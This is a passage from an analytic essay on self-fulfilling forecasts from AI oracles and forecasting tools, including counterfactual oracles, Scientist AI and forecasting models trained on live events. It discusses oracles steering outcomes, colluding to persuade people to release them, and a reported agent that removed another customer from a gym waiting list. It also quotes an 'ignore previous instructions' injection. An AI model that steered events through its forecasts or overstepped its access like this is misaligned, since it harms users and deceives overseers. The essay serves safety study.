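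This is what people want from a warning. If the oracle predicts that a flood will kill 200 people, and the town evacuates and only three die, the warning worked even though the forecast was wrong. Holtman (2021) says in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that someone who asks about future risks wants self-defeating predictions. But the design removes only the incentive to cause harm. Like the consequence-blind predictor, the oracle can still start a run by honestly announcing 0.35.

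The oracle can also learn only about events that happen when its answer is hidden. For it to learn whether a medical treatment works, doctors would have to test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the forecast.

Holtman proposes a version that never actually erases an answer. The system works out the best answer for an imaginary world in which its screen stays blank, then displays that answer in the real world. Because the system never observes what people do when the screen is blank, it has to infer this. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

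Developers don't need to hide answers from readers if they train a language model only on past questions. They might need to if they train it on live forecasts that people use. The software would be simple, and the main drawbacks would be leaving some questions unanswered and waiting for outcomes. Keeping an answer from everyone would be much harder. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that once an answer is erased, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Thousands of people may ask a popular model the same question on the same day. Its developer would have to refuse all of them, and they could still ask a competitor's model.

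### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the answers to a short list that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and it is hard to see how either answer could persuade someone to release the oracle. For a longer list, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Choosing among 32 answers conveys 5 bits of information, while 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey up to about 8,300 bits.

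Limiting the oracle to a list of answers does not prevent steering unless its reward also covers only the present answer. The finance ministry's oracle chose among ten plans each time. Each choice carried only 3.3 bits, but 300 choices added up to about 1,000 bits, enough to move the ministry's policy. An oracle whose only goal is its reward for today's answer gains nothing by coordinating 300 answers, but one with a goal of its own could use them to pursue it, however short the list is.

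Splitting a question between oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but need to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can't, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message, since both would gain if the message worked.

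This oracle can still make its answers come true, because people read them. Suppose it has to name which of ten small companies' shares will rise most this week, and investors rush to buy whichever one it names. Any answer it gives will then be correct, so the oracle decides the winner. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

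Some less obvious questions also work. A funder could ask which research project on a list is most likely to succeed, fund both that project and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did than the random one.

Developers could easily apply the short list to today's language models by having the software block every token except the permitted answers. But this would remove most of the reason people use these models, since a model limited to 32 answers can't explain its reasoning, draft a letter or write a program. The design suits a few high-stakes decisions where a choice without an explanation is useful.

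### Making predictors compete

A decision-maker could avoid some self-fulfilling forecasts by asking what would happen under each available option. Each forecast then assumes a particular decision, so the choice of decision can't make it come true. But this gives the predictor a new way to gain by giving dishonest forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains the problem using an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm.

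Suppose that plan A would save a bank with a probability of 50% and plan B with a probability of 25%. The ministry will pick whichever looks better. It grades the predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so higher scores are better. If the predictor is honest, the ministry picks A and the expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the ministry picks B, and the honest forecast for B has an expected score of

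0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56

which is better, because B is more predictable. The lie about A costs nothing, since nobody ever tries A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single predictor can solve this problem if the ministry always picks the option that looks best and the rule treats all outcomes alike. A rule that favoured good outcomes could solve it, but somebody would have to write down how good every outcome is.

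Hudson proposes asking two predictors and giving each one its own score minus the other's. For each plan, the ministry uses the more hopeful forecast. If both predictors understate A's chance, the ministry picks B and both get zero. But if one of them switches to an accurate forecast, the ministry picks A. The accurate predictor's own score is then −0.69 and the other's is −0.92, so the accurate one gains 0.22 and the other loses 0.22. Exaggerating also lowers a predictor's score. A predictor that forecasts a 90% chance for B gets B chosen, but then loses 1.19 to a rival that forecast 25%.

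When both predictors are honest, both score zero whichever plan the ministry picks, so neither gains if it picks a more predictable one. Hudson proved that whenever neither predictor could gain by changing its forecasts, the ministry picks the best plan and both forecasts for that plan are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those of this zero-sum form have this property. The forecasts for rejected plans can still be somewhat wrong.

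The proof assumes that the predictors have the same information, including the true probabilities, and no goal beyond their own scores. Two copies of a model that share another goal might cooperate instead of competing. The options also have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor choosing a restaurant asks for forecasts about each one without specifying a dish, so a forecast can still influence what the professor orders. Adding such details creates more options, but repeatedly halving the list finds the best of 1,000 in ten rounds.

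Hudson tested the idea in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to influence the choice of action. Their forecasts became less accurate overall, and the benefit to the user stopped growing. Models trained in competition didn't learn to influence the choice, and competition also reduced this behaviour in models that had already learned it.

The method could work with current language models. A single model can compete with itself if the software randomly switches off different parts of the network for each of two forecasts, as Hudson did. This roughly doubles the computation for each forecast. The method also needs many real decisions with known results, which are harder to provide. It is of little use to the newspaper, because depositors react to the printed forecast itself, so a printed forecast of 0.98 would cause the run and beat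 a rival forecast of 0.10.

### Reporting every self-consistent answer

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual oracle describes a world where nobody read its answer, which is not the world its reader is in. Heitzig thinks it is fine for answers to influence people, since that is why people ask, but sees a danger in letting the oracle choose between several answers that would each come true.

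In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announced a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the announcement would make that number correct. By picking one, the oracle makes a decision about her company she never asked it to make. Heitzig therefore wants the oracle to report a set of probabilities, selected by a fixed rule.

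It isn't enough for the true probability to fall somewhere in the reported set. The set containing only 0.1 passes this test and so does the set containing only 0.9, which leaves the oracle with the same choice as before. The range from 0 to 1 also passes, and tells the founder nothing. Heitzig's stricter condition is

C = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C }

Here C is the reported set and f(C′) is the probability of success if readers act as though the answer had been C′. The parts include the empty set, which stands for getting no answer. However readers narrow the answer down, the resulting probability is still in the set, and the set contains nothing else. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle reports that one. To find it, the software starts with the probability if there is no answer, adds the probability that would result from announcing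 that number, and continues until nothing new appears. (In some cases the process only approaches the answer.)

In the bank example, the chance of a run without a forecast is 0.10, and announcing 0.10 doesn't change it, so the oracle reports only 0.10. If the bank's accounts are worse and the chance without a forecast is 0.35, announcing 0.35 raises it to 0.98. If readers also panic when they see both numbers, the oracle reports 0.35 and 0.98. The editor can then at least see that printing the forecast is dangerous.

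The smallest set can leave out possibilities that people would want to know about. In Heitzig's worked version of the startup example, the chance of success is 0.4 without a forecast, and the smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few scattered points up to 0.40. It contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9, although either would come true if announced. A variant of the rule includes every self-fulfilling number, but its answer is everything from 0.10 to 0.90, a range too wide to help a founder much.

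Developers could try this with a current language model, without retraining it, by using a scaffold to prompt it for a prediction of what would happen after each possible announcement. Covering every interval with whole percentages at both ends would take 5,151 predictions, though there are shortcuts when readers react in simple ways. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation. Language models answer conditional questions like these less well than ordinary ones, and only the announcement the oracle makes can be tested against an outcome. Also, unless the oracle's estimates of readers' reactions are honest, the rule doesn't stop it from choosing.

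### Scientist AI: recording who said what

Scientist AI is meant to make those estimates honest in the first place. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a system that explains what it observes instead of imitating or pleasing people. They wanted it to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more intelligent systems safely. Their 2026 paper specifies the Predictor, the part that makes predictions, in much more detail.

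The first step is to label every record in the training data as either a fact or a "communication act". Facts include direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else is labelled a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, a company states that its product is safe. The data records that the company said so and leaves open whether the product is safe.

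Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that 80% of such products are safe, and that companies call 99% of safe products and 90% of unsafe ones safe. A text predictor asked to complete the company's press release should give "safe" a probability of about 97%, because that is how often companies write it. The probability that the product is safe, given the statement, is

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 0.81

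so the statement is hardly evidence at all. If the product also passes an independent test that 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones pass, the probability rises to 98%. A text predictor's answer depends on which author it imitates, while the Predictor should give the same answer whoever wrote the press release.

A second component, the Explainer, makes the Predictor learn about facts that nobody recorded directly. For each claim in the data, it proposes statements that might explain why somebody made the claim, always including the statement that the claim is true. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities so that together they account for the data. Bengio and colleagues expect true statements to receive high probabilities because one fact can explain what many unconnected people say. When a user later asks a question, the Explainer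 can again propose relevant statements, which the user can inspect along with the answer.

Bengio and colleagues expect labelling to also give partial protection against prompt injection, though not against someone who tampers with the labelling itself. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system records that somebody wrote them and need not treat them as an instruction.

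### An objective that ignores consequences

The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow by Bayes' theorem from some starting assumptions and the data. The training loss is zero only if every answer matches the posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for questions about the whole world, but Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would bring the Predictor closer to it. The posterior itself can be wrong if the data is limited or the starting assumptions are bad.

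Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it may reward or select a version of the Predictor for what its answers cause. This rules out both training on users' reactions and the newspaper editor's method of keeping whichever model had the better record on live forecasts. Developers may add later events to the data for a new version, but only as ordinary records to be explained.

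In Bengio and colleagues' mathematical version of this condition, swapping two futures that are equally likely given the past must make no difference to training. To illustrate what the same condition would mean for a finished predictor, they use a number that moves one step left or right at a time, where the published forecast affects the chance of each direction. Left and right are interchangeable at the start. If the predictor's forecasts push the number towards 10 from some position on the right, they must push it equally hard towards −10 from the matching position on the left. The predictor therefore can't drive the number to 10 from every position. Bengio and colleagues point out that the condition would still let it hold the number at zero, because zero stays in the same place when left and right are swapped.

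The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers, and a scaffold uses those forecasts to decide what to publish. If several forecasts would each come true if published, the scaffold picks one by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. In the bank example, it would pick 0.10. Under the 2025 proposal, the system would instead have predicted what happens in an imagined world that it doesn't affect, much like a counterfactual oracle.

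A guardrail then compares the risk of publishing the answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures risk in log-odds, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.35 without a forecast and 0.98 with one. Publishing raises the log-odds from −0.62 to 3.89, an increase of 4.5. If the designers allow an increase of at most 0.5, the newspaper does not print the forecast.

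But readers who know about this rule may take a blank space as a sign that the bank is in trouble. The guardrail relies on saying nothing being the cautious choice, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true.

### What the safety theorem proves

Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any band with about the same loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The bound holds at every step of training, for any harm that the designers specify. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, according to the Bayesian posterior, using it with the guardrail in place would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen threshold, compared with a system that never answers.

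The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors after training is at most C × R. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. The theorem formally assumes only that C is finite and that training can't produce a Predictor that had no chance of occurring at the start.

Bengio and colleagues use the example of a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies to show why R should be tiny for harms that need many coordinated errors. The Predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies for the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users over 100 critical replies each. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

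The example's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so one learned mistake can produce thousands of matching errors. Suppose that one Predictor in 100 had learned that agreeing with a distressed person is always harmless. It might approve all 10,000 replies for that reason, and R would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes. They also say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

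Testing could show that an estimate of R is too low, if researchers found many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but it could hardly show that the risk is tiny. If developers trained 300 Predictors and found none dangerous, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such training runs produce a dangerous Predictor, and 300 large training runs would be extremely expensive.

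Another, simpler argument doesn't need C or R. If the Predictor gets close enough to the posterior, it becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. But the posterior's safety there isn't guaranteed either, because small risks from many answers could add up to a large one.

Several other premises matter in practice. Developers need a reliable way to label text, and the 2026 paper sets requirements for this but provides no algorithm. The Predictor has to learn that "the product is safe" is about the product, not about what people say. Its answers have to approach the posterior on the questions people really ask, and the data must not have been chosen to produce a harmful result. Bengio and colleagues argue for these premises but leave to future work any tests of the labelling and of whether the Predictor learns what statements mean. The paper therefore gives no evidence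 that the premises hold at the scale of current language models.

### Honest answers in the wrong hands

Even if a Predictor met every requirement, people would still act on its answers, and it could give the landlord a truthful answer that recommends lying about the damp. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, and the guardrail can help only with harms that its designers thought to specify.

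People can also build the Predictor into an agent, as its designers intend. In Lu and Bengio's description, a scaffold receives a goal and proposes actions, and the Predictor estimates their consequences before the agent acts. In one case they describe, an Australian user asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, removed the person at the front of the queue and couldn't put them back. A Predictor that checked each step could have warned that another customer would lose their place.

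The same Predictor would make the agent more dangerous if someone removed the check and used the Predictor to choose the steps, as the landlord's program did with its model, because better predictions would lead to better plans. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't rule out this use. Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as one of several layers of protection, along with independent monitoring and limits on what an agent can access.

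The Predictor might also contain information that it can't or doesn't put into words. The Explainer must state its reasons, and training penalises reasons that don't support the answer, but Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem.

### Could developers build Scientist AI from a language model?

For the full design, Bengio and colleagues want to train a new model rather than start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate what people write. They argue that the Predictor could use the same architecture, data and computing power as an ordinary language model, and that labelling the text loses no information.

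Labelling would still take a lot of computation, because another model would have to read the trillions of tokens in the training data. Running a network over a text takes roughly a third of the computation needed to train it on that text, so reading the data with a labelling model as large as the Predictor would alone add about a third to the computation needed for training. A smaller model would need less computation but would probably make more mistakes. The Explainer also uses extra computation every time someone asks a difficult question.

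Developers could adopt parts of the design sooner. To gather evidence, Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on labelled text with the new objective, although the model might retain behaviour from its earlier training. Developers could also use a current model to check an agent's actions, which would require at least one extra prediction per action. Keeping live outcomes and users' reactions out of training would require no new technology, but developers would have to give up thumbs-up ratings, engagement tests and rewards for completing real tasks, which they now use to make their products popular and their agents capable.

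## Which of these dangers apply to AI forecasting tools?

AI forecasting tools are closer to the oracle of the 2012 debate than most other products are. People ask them about the future and use the answers to make decisions. Developers also train some of them on whether past events happened rather than on what users like, which removes the reward that teaches chat assistants to please people. Several other dangers remain, most of which don't require the model to have a goal.

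### How a forecasting tool works

Most tools put an ordinary language model inside a scaffold. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool of this kind, built on GPT-4o at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The scaffold had the model search for news and opinion articles, summarise the key facts, list reasons for and against the event, and weigh each reason. The model then adjusted for the news media's preference for bad and sensational stories, wrote down a tentative probability, and checked it before giving a final one.

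Newer tools divide the research among several copies of a model. In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked a tool from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes the tool had started three copies and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. The forecast cost $8. According to the tool's explanation, the drop would require several difficult things, including finding treatments for more than 200 viruses and persuading people to use them against a mild illness. A rival tool from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

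The copies often disagree. In the system that *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes, a supervisor model compares their reasoning and runs more searches to settle the differences. The last step is a statistical correction called Platt scaling, which turns the combined probability p into a new one, p′:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

The developer picks the values of a and b that would have given the best scores on past questions. If the models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, a is greater than 1. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, for example, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, while 50% stays the same.

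Phan and colleagues hoped that such tools would make policymakers less biased, warn the public about severe risks, and act as a neutral third party in heated debates. Alexander's case for them is mostly about cost. A team of human superforecasters can take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars, so few institutions hire one. With an AI tool, anyone who reads about an ambitious charity can spend $8 on a forecast of whether its plan will work. De Neufville adds that a single probability isn't much help in making a decision. People also need to know why something is likely and what would change it, and AI can answer those questions cheaply.

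Alexander doubts that the public will take much notice of AI forecasts, since people already ignore the good advice they could get from a chatbot. Harford points out that when a machine does the forecasting, people lose the benefits of doing it themselves. Working through possible futures makes experts and decision-makers think together, and research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

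### Training on questions that already have answers

Developers can also train the model itself to forecast. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used 2,113 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. All of them had resolved after the release of the model being trained, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. For each question, the model made its forecast as of a date 7 to 90 days before the outcome. It could run up to three web searches, with filters to remove anything published after that date, and it couldn't see the market price. Its reward was one minus its Brier score on the question.

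Training reduced the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 new questions, the model had a Brier score of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, which cost about twenty times as much to run. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues left out any whose outcome was nearly certain according to market prices, but the market still scored 0.189.

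In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked their model about each event on several dates, giving it only the news available by each date, which improved its forecasts. They also found that a standard setting in GRPO, a popular training method, can make a model misreport its probabilities even when the scoring rule is proper. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The standard setting divides each answer's difference from that average by how much the scores vary within the group.

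Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's answers vary slightly around 0.8. If the event happens, the answers are all nearly right and their scores hardly differ. If it doesn't happen, their scores differ about four times as much. Dividing by the variation therefore gives too much weight to the cases where the event happens. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training now pulls the answers towards

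(0.8 / 0.2) / (0.8 / 0.2 + 0.2 / 0.8) = 0.94

and the target rises further as the answers do. When Ye and colleagues left out the division, the probabilities improved, while the model picked the right outcome about as often as before.

Neither of these models could have earned a higher reward by steering anyone, because the events were over before training began. Hudson warns that a model trained only on past events might still start to steer people once it is in use and knows that it has influence. That is possible, but this kind of training would not reward it for learning to steer.

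### When live training would bring the incentive back

Questions about past events eventually become outdated, and a single overlooked web page can reveal the answer. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by training models on events that hadn't happened yet. Each evening, their system collected 500 questions due to resolve the next day and had three small models research and answer them. The following evening, it looked up the outcomes and updated the models according to their Brier scores. It discarded about a third of the questions because no answer was available in time. The forecasts generally improved over eight days of training.

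Training a forecasting model on how events turn out doesn't reward it for steering them as long as nobody reads its forecasts beforehand. Many of the questions also concern things that no forecast could change, such as the temperature in Dallas. Training on live forecasts, made before the outcomes are known, creates an incentive to steer only if the developer publishes the forecasts, readers can affect the events, and the training rewards the model for that effect.

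The way training compares answers can affect whether it favours self-fulfilling forecasts. Han and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question against the same outcome. Suppose a model gives two answers to the question about the bank, 0.10 and 0.98, and the newspaper prints one of them at random. If it prints 0.98, depositors panic, and the expected score for 0.98 is better by 0.77. If it prints 0.10, they stay calm, and 0.10 is better by the same amount. On average, training favours neither. But if the developer prints 0.10 about one bank and 0.98 about another, then compares their scores of 0.09 and 0.02 (lower is better), training favours the answer that causes bank runs.

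So comparing answers to a single question gives some protection, much like Hudson's competing predictors. A developer would lose this protection by keeping the daily version of the model with the best record on published forecasts. Customers could unintentionally have the same effect by choosing the tool with the best public record, which would favour tools whose forecasts come true partly because people believe them. Hudson lists economic competition among the pressures that could produce steering.

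Some tools also learn before the outcome is known. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes an agent that returns to an open question as new evidence appears and uses the changes to identify what it missed earlier. If the agent's first forecast was reported in the news, some of the new evidence may be a reaction to that forecast.

### When the people who decide an event read the forecast

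Even an honest forecast with no incentive behind it can change what happens. Phan and colleagues suggested that news stories about SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, could show the probability that it would become law. The bill's supporters, its opponents and the governor's staff all read those stories. A forecast of 10% might persuade donors to save their money for another bill. Phan and colleagues also warned that forecasts can be self-fulfilling, and that people may trust a machine's probabilities too readily or neglect unlikely disasters.

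*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* offers a partial solution, which it illustrates with a simplified Covid example. Officials impose social distancing whenever a forecaster gives more than a 50% chance of many cases, and distancing always works. Any single forecast is then wrong, because a high one leads officials to prevent the cases and a low one lets the virus spread. But the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few cases with it. Both forecasts stay true whatever the officials do, because forecasts affect the number of cases only through the decision about distancing, which each forecast already specifies.

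Climate scientists do something similar when they predict temperatures for several scenarios of future pollution. The method works only if the conditions cover every way the forecast could affect the outcome.

### The treaty with a 1% chance

Alexander also asked both tools about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's tool gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. These forecasts were unwelcome because Alexander's movement had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty.

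The following numbers are invented to illustrate how a forecast like this could make itself true. Suppose that the treaty has a 3% chance if all its supporters keep working for it and a 0.5% chance if they all stop. If a share s of them continue, the chance is

0.5% + 2.5% × s

Suppose a forecasting tool gives a 1% chance of success when the actual chance is 3% because all the supporters are still working. Four out of five supporters read the forecast and decide to spend their time on something else. The chance falls to 0.5% + 2.5% × 0.2 = 1%, which makes the forecast correct. A forecast of 3% would also have been correct if everyone had carried on working.

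A tool that chose between these two forecasts by expected Brier score would pick the discouraging one, which scores 0.0099 against 0.0291 for the other (lower is better). There is no evidence that either company's tool does this. But even if a tool gave the discouraging forecast by mistake, the supporters' reaction alone would make it more accurate.

A conditional forecast avoids the problem. The tool could report a 3% chance if supporters keep up their present effort and 0.5% if they stop. Some readers might still give up, but that wouldn't affect the accuracy of either number. The others could see that their work adds 2.5 percentage points and decide whether that is worth the effort. Many would probably decide that it is, for a treaty this important.

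The condition would have to cover the negotiators too, since they might lose interest after reading that the treaty had little chance. It would also have to be about the effect of the supporters' work, since people tend to keep working when talks are going well anyway. FutureSearch added forecasts of cause and effect to its tool after seeing a draft of Alexander's essay.

Alexander still supported the treaty, reasoning that the question was too different from those on which these tools have forecast well. That is fair, given how badly forecasters have done on AI, though Alexander admits that it looks bad to reject the tools the first time they give an unwelcome answer. The difference between 1% and 2.2% is also too small for an ordinary accuracy record to show which tool is better at questions like this. If the true chance were 2.2%, a forecast of 1% would worsen the expected Brier score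 by only 0.00014.

### Forecasters with money on the outcome

Some makers of forecasting tools also use them to bet. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another company said it was beating the stock market by 25%.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster has nothing else to gain from the forecast. Suppose a company believes that a bill has a 40% chance of passing. It buys 100,000 contracts that pay $1 each if the bill passes, at 40 cents each, and then publishes a forecast of 60%. Traders who trust the company push the price up to 50 cents, and the company sells its contracts for a profit of $10,000. The lie worsens its expected Brier score on that question by 0.2² = 0.04, which is only 0.00004 when averaged over 1,000 questions. No accuracy record would reveal this, and the company can earn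 more as more people trust it.

A stake in the outcome can also tempt people to change the event or the record of it. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz describes how strangers threatened a journalist to make him change his report of a missile strike, because they had bet $900,000 on a prediction market.

Alexander considers AI forecasters safer than prediction markets in this respect, because an AI isn't trying to win the user's money. That may be true of the model, but not of a company that sells forecasts and also bets on them. Alexander reports no sign that either company misleads its customers. Alexander also expects prediction markets to help people decide which tool to trust when different companies' tools disagree, since the most accurate tools will win money from the others. But a tool that places bets does more than answer questions.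 If its developer also trained it on its betting profits, it would have a reason to move prices and events in its favour.

### Many users, the same mistakes

The average of many people's forecasts is usually better than most of the individual forecasts, because independent errors partly cancel out. Averaging forecasts from several language models may help less if the models make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 resolved Metaculus questions without a search engine. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro puts the usual figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3.

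If the errors of k forecasters have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as good as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, this comes to about 1.2. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the most that any number of such models could be worth.)

However, this correlation exaggerates how many faults the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so chance in the outcome adds the same error to every forecast. Suppose each event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters typically miss that figure by 20 percentage points, independently of each other. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, because chance contributes 0.25 to the variance of each one's errors and their own mistakes only 0.04.

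All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence that they share a fault. Asking more models of the same kind wouldn't remove this bias, but Platt scaling could if the developer had enough past questions to estimate its size.

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but mostly because both were closer to the truth. After allowing for that, the crowd moved only about 0.2 percentage points for every 10 points that separated it from the models, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than these models, so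 they had little reason to copy the models' answers. People who know less about forecasting might rely on the models more.

The models seem to have learned some of their biases from people. Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of a "yes" on technology questions by 25 percentage points, almost exactly as much as the models did. Across five subjects, the crowd's biases and the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87, though five subjects are too few to be sure. A person who asks an AI for a second opinion may therefore get an answer that shares their own bias and take it as confirmation.

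Tools with shared faults can still help each of their users. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and Karger (2024) gave each of 991 participants an AI assistant to consult on six forecasting questions. The control group's assistant was a weaker model that gave no specific forecasting advice. Participants with either of two stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group, even though the researchers had designed one of the two to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before.

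The danger comes when many people act on the same mistake. Suppose ten neighbouring countries use the same model to estimate their chance of being attacked, and it overestimates this chance for all of them. Each country moves troops to its borders as a precaution, which makes an attack more likely and so makes the other countries' forecasts more accurate. If the countries had ten independent sources of advice, some would probably not move troops.

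### Better plans for agents

An agent that forecasts well can also plan well, because it can estimate where each possible step would lead. Cheap forecasts make this practical. Afifi and colleagues' model costs about 1.1 cents per question, compared with 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.5, so an agent could compare 1,000 possible steps for $11 instead of $240. The agent might be the landlord's program or one with much more ambitious goals.

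Damien Laird, who writes about forecasting global catastrophes, considered this danger in 2023, when language models were still poor forecasters. Laird was nervous because many arguments for AI catastrophe involve a system that plans far ahead, but expected research on AI forecasting to reduce the risk from AI on balance. Some plans for making powerful AI safe use weaker systems to help control stronger ones, and the weaker systems would need to forecast accurately. Forecasting also lets researchers compare a model's claims with what happens, and written explanations let them examine its reasoning.

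Laird also suggested that this research mostly reveals abilities that a model already has. That was reasonable when forecasting tools were just prompts, but it fits less well now that developers train models to search for and weigh evidence. The main limit on agents at present is that AI systems are worse at predicting what would happen if someone took a particular action. Developers want to fix this because people who need advice ask for these predictions. An agent could use the same ability that predicts whether the treaty supporters' work makes a difference to predict which of its own actions would make a difference.

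### Who controls the forecasts?

If one company's tool became the standard source of forecasts, that company could influence many decisions without giving anyone an order. Harford finds it "not wholly reassuring" that the world's most powerful companies would control such systems. Alexander thinks a company's tools might be biased, or governments might force them to give different answers in different countries. In July 2026, FutureSearch's tool was the only specialised one Alexander knew of that was open to the public. Large AI companies can probably copy such tools easily. That would give users more choice at first, but it could leave forecasting under the control of the few firms that already dominate AI.

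Véliz's 2026 book *Prophecy* makes a broader criticism and argues that many predictions are "power plays in disguise". One of her examples is a court astrologer whom Louis XI of France had decided to kill. When the king asked the astrologer how long he had left to live, the astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, and the king spared him. *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026) applies this criticism to technology executives who say that their products will transform the world. People who believe them buy the products and so make the prediction come true. Véliz recommends asking who is making a prediction, what evidence they have and who benefits if people believe it.

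This part of the criticism fits the theory of performative prediction well. A forecast can fulfil itself only if people believe it, so scepticism makes this less likely. But scepticism can also be harmful, because a town that ignores a correct flood warning will not prepare for the flood.

Véliz goes further and argues that more accurate predictions about people are a sign of manipulation and tyranny. It is easy to predict where a prisoner will be tomorrow, for example. This shows that control makes people predictable, but predictions can also improve without it. A tool can forecast an election better by reading more past results, without affecting any votes. Véliz also calls language models "the ultimate bullshitters", designed to sound convincing without regard for the truth. That description fits an assistant trained to please its users better than it fits a forecaster trained on actual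 outcomes.

Her question about who benefits still applies to an accurate tool. A company could answer every question honestly and still choose which forecasts to publish, when to publish them and which customers get them first.

### Precautions

A developer that trains a forecasting tool on live events should use only forecasts that nobody has read. This is easier for a forecasting company than for a newspaper with a counterfactual oracle, because the company can have its tool answer extra questions that no customer asked. Han and colleagues' system automatically generated about 2,000 candidate questions a day. The extra questions should resemble the ones customers ask, since practice on weather questions may not help much with forecasts about treaties. Public rankings of forecasting tools could also use unread forecasts, so that customers don't reward tools for influencing events.

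Unread forecasts can also help to detect influence. Suppose a company withholds a random sample of its forecasts, and these have an average Brier score of 0.09 while the published ones average 0.07. The published forecasts may then be changing the events they predict. If scores on single questions typically vary by about 0.2, the company would need roughly 1,600 questions in each group to have a good chance of detecting this difference. It could therefore test for influence across all its forecasts, but not on a single treaty.

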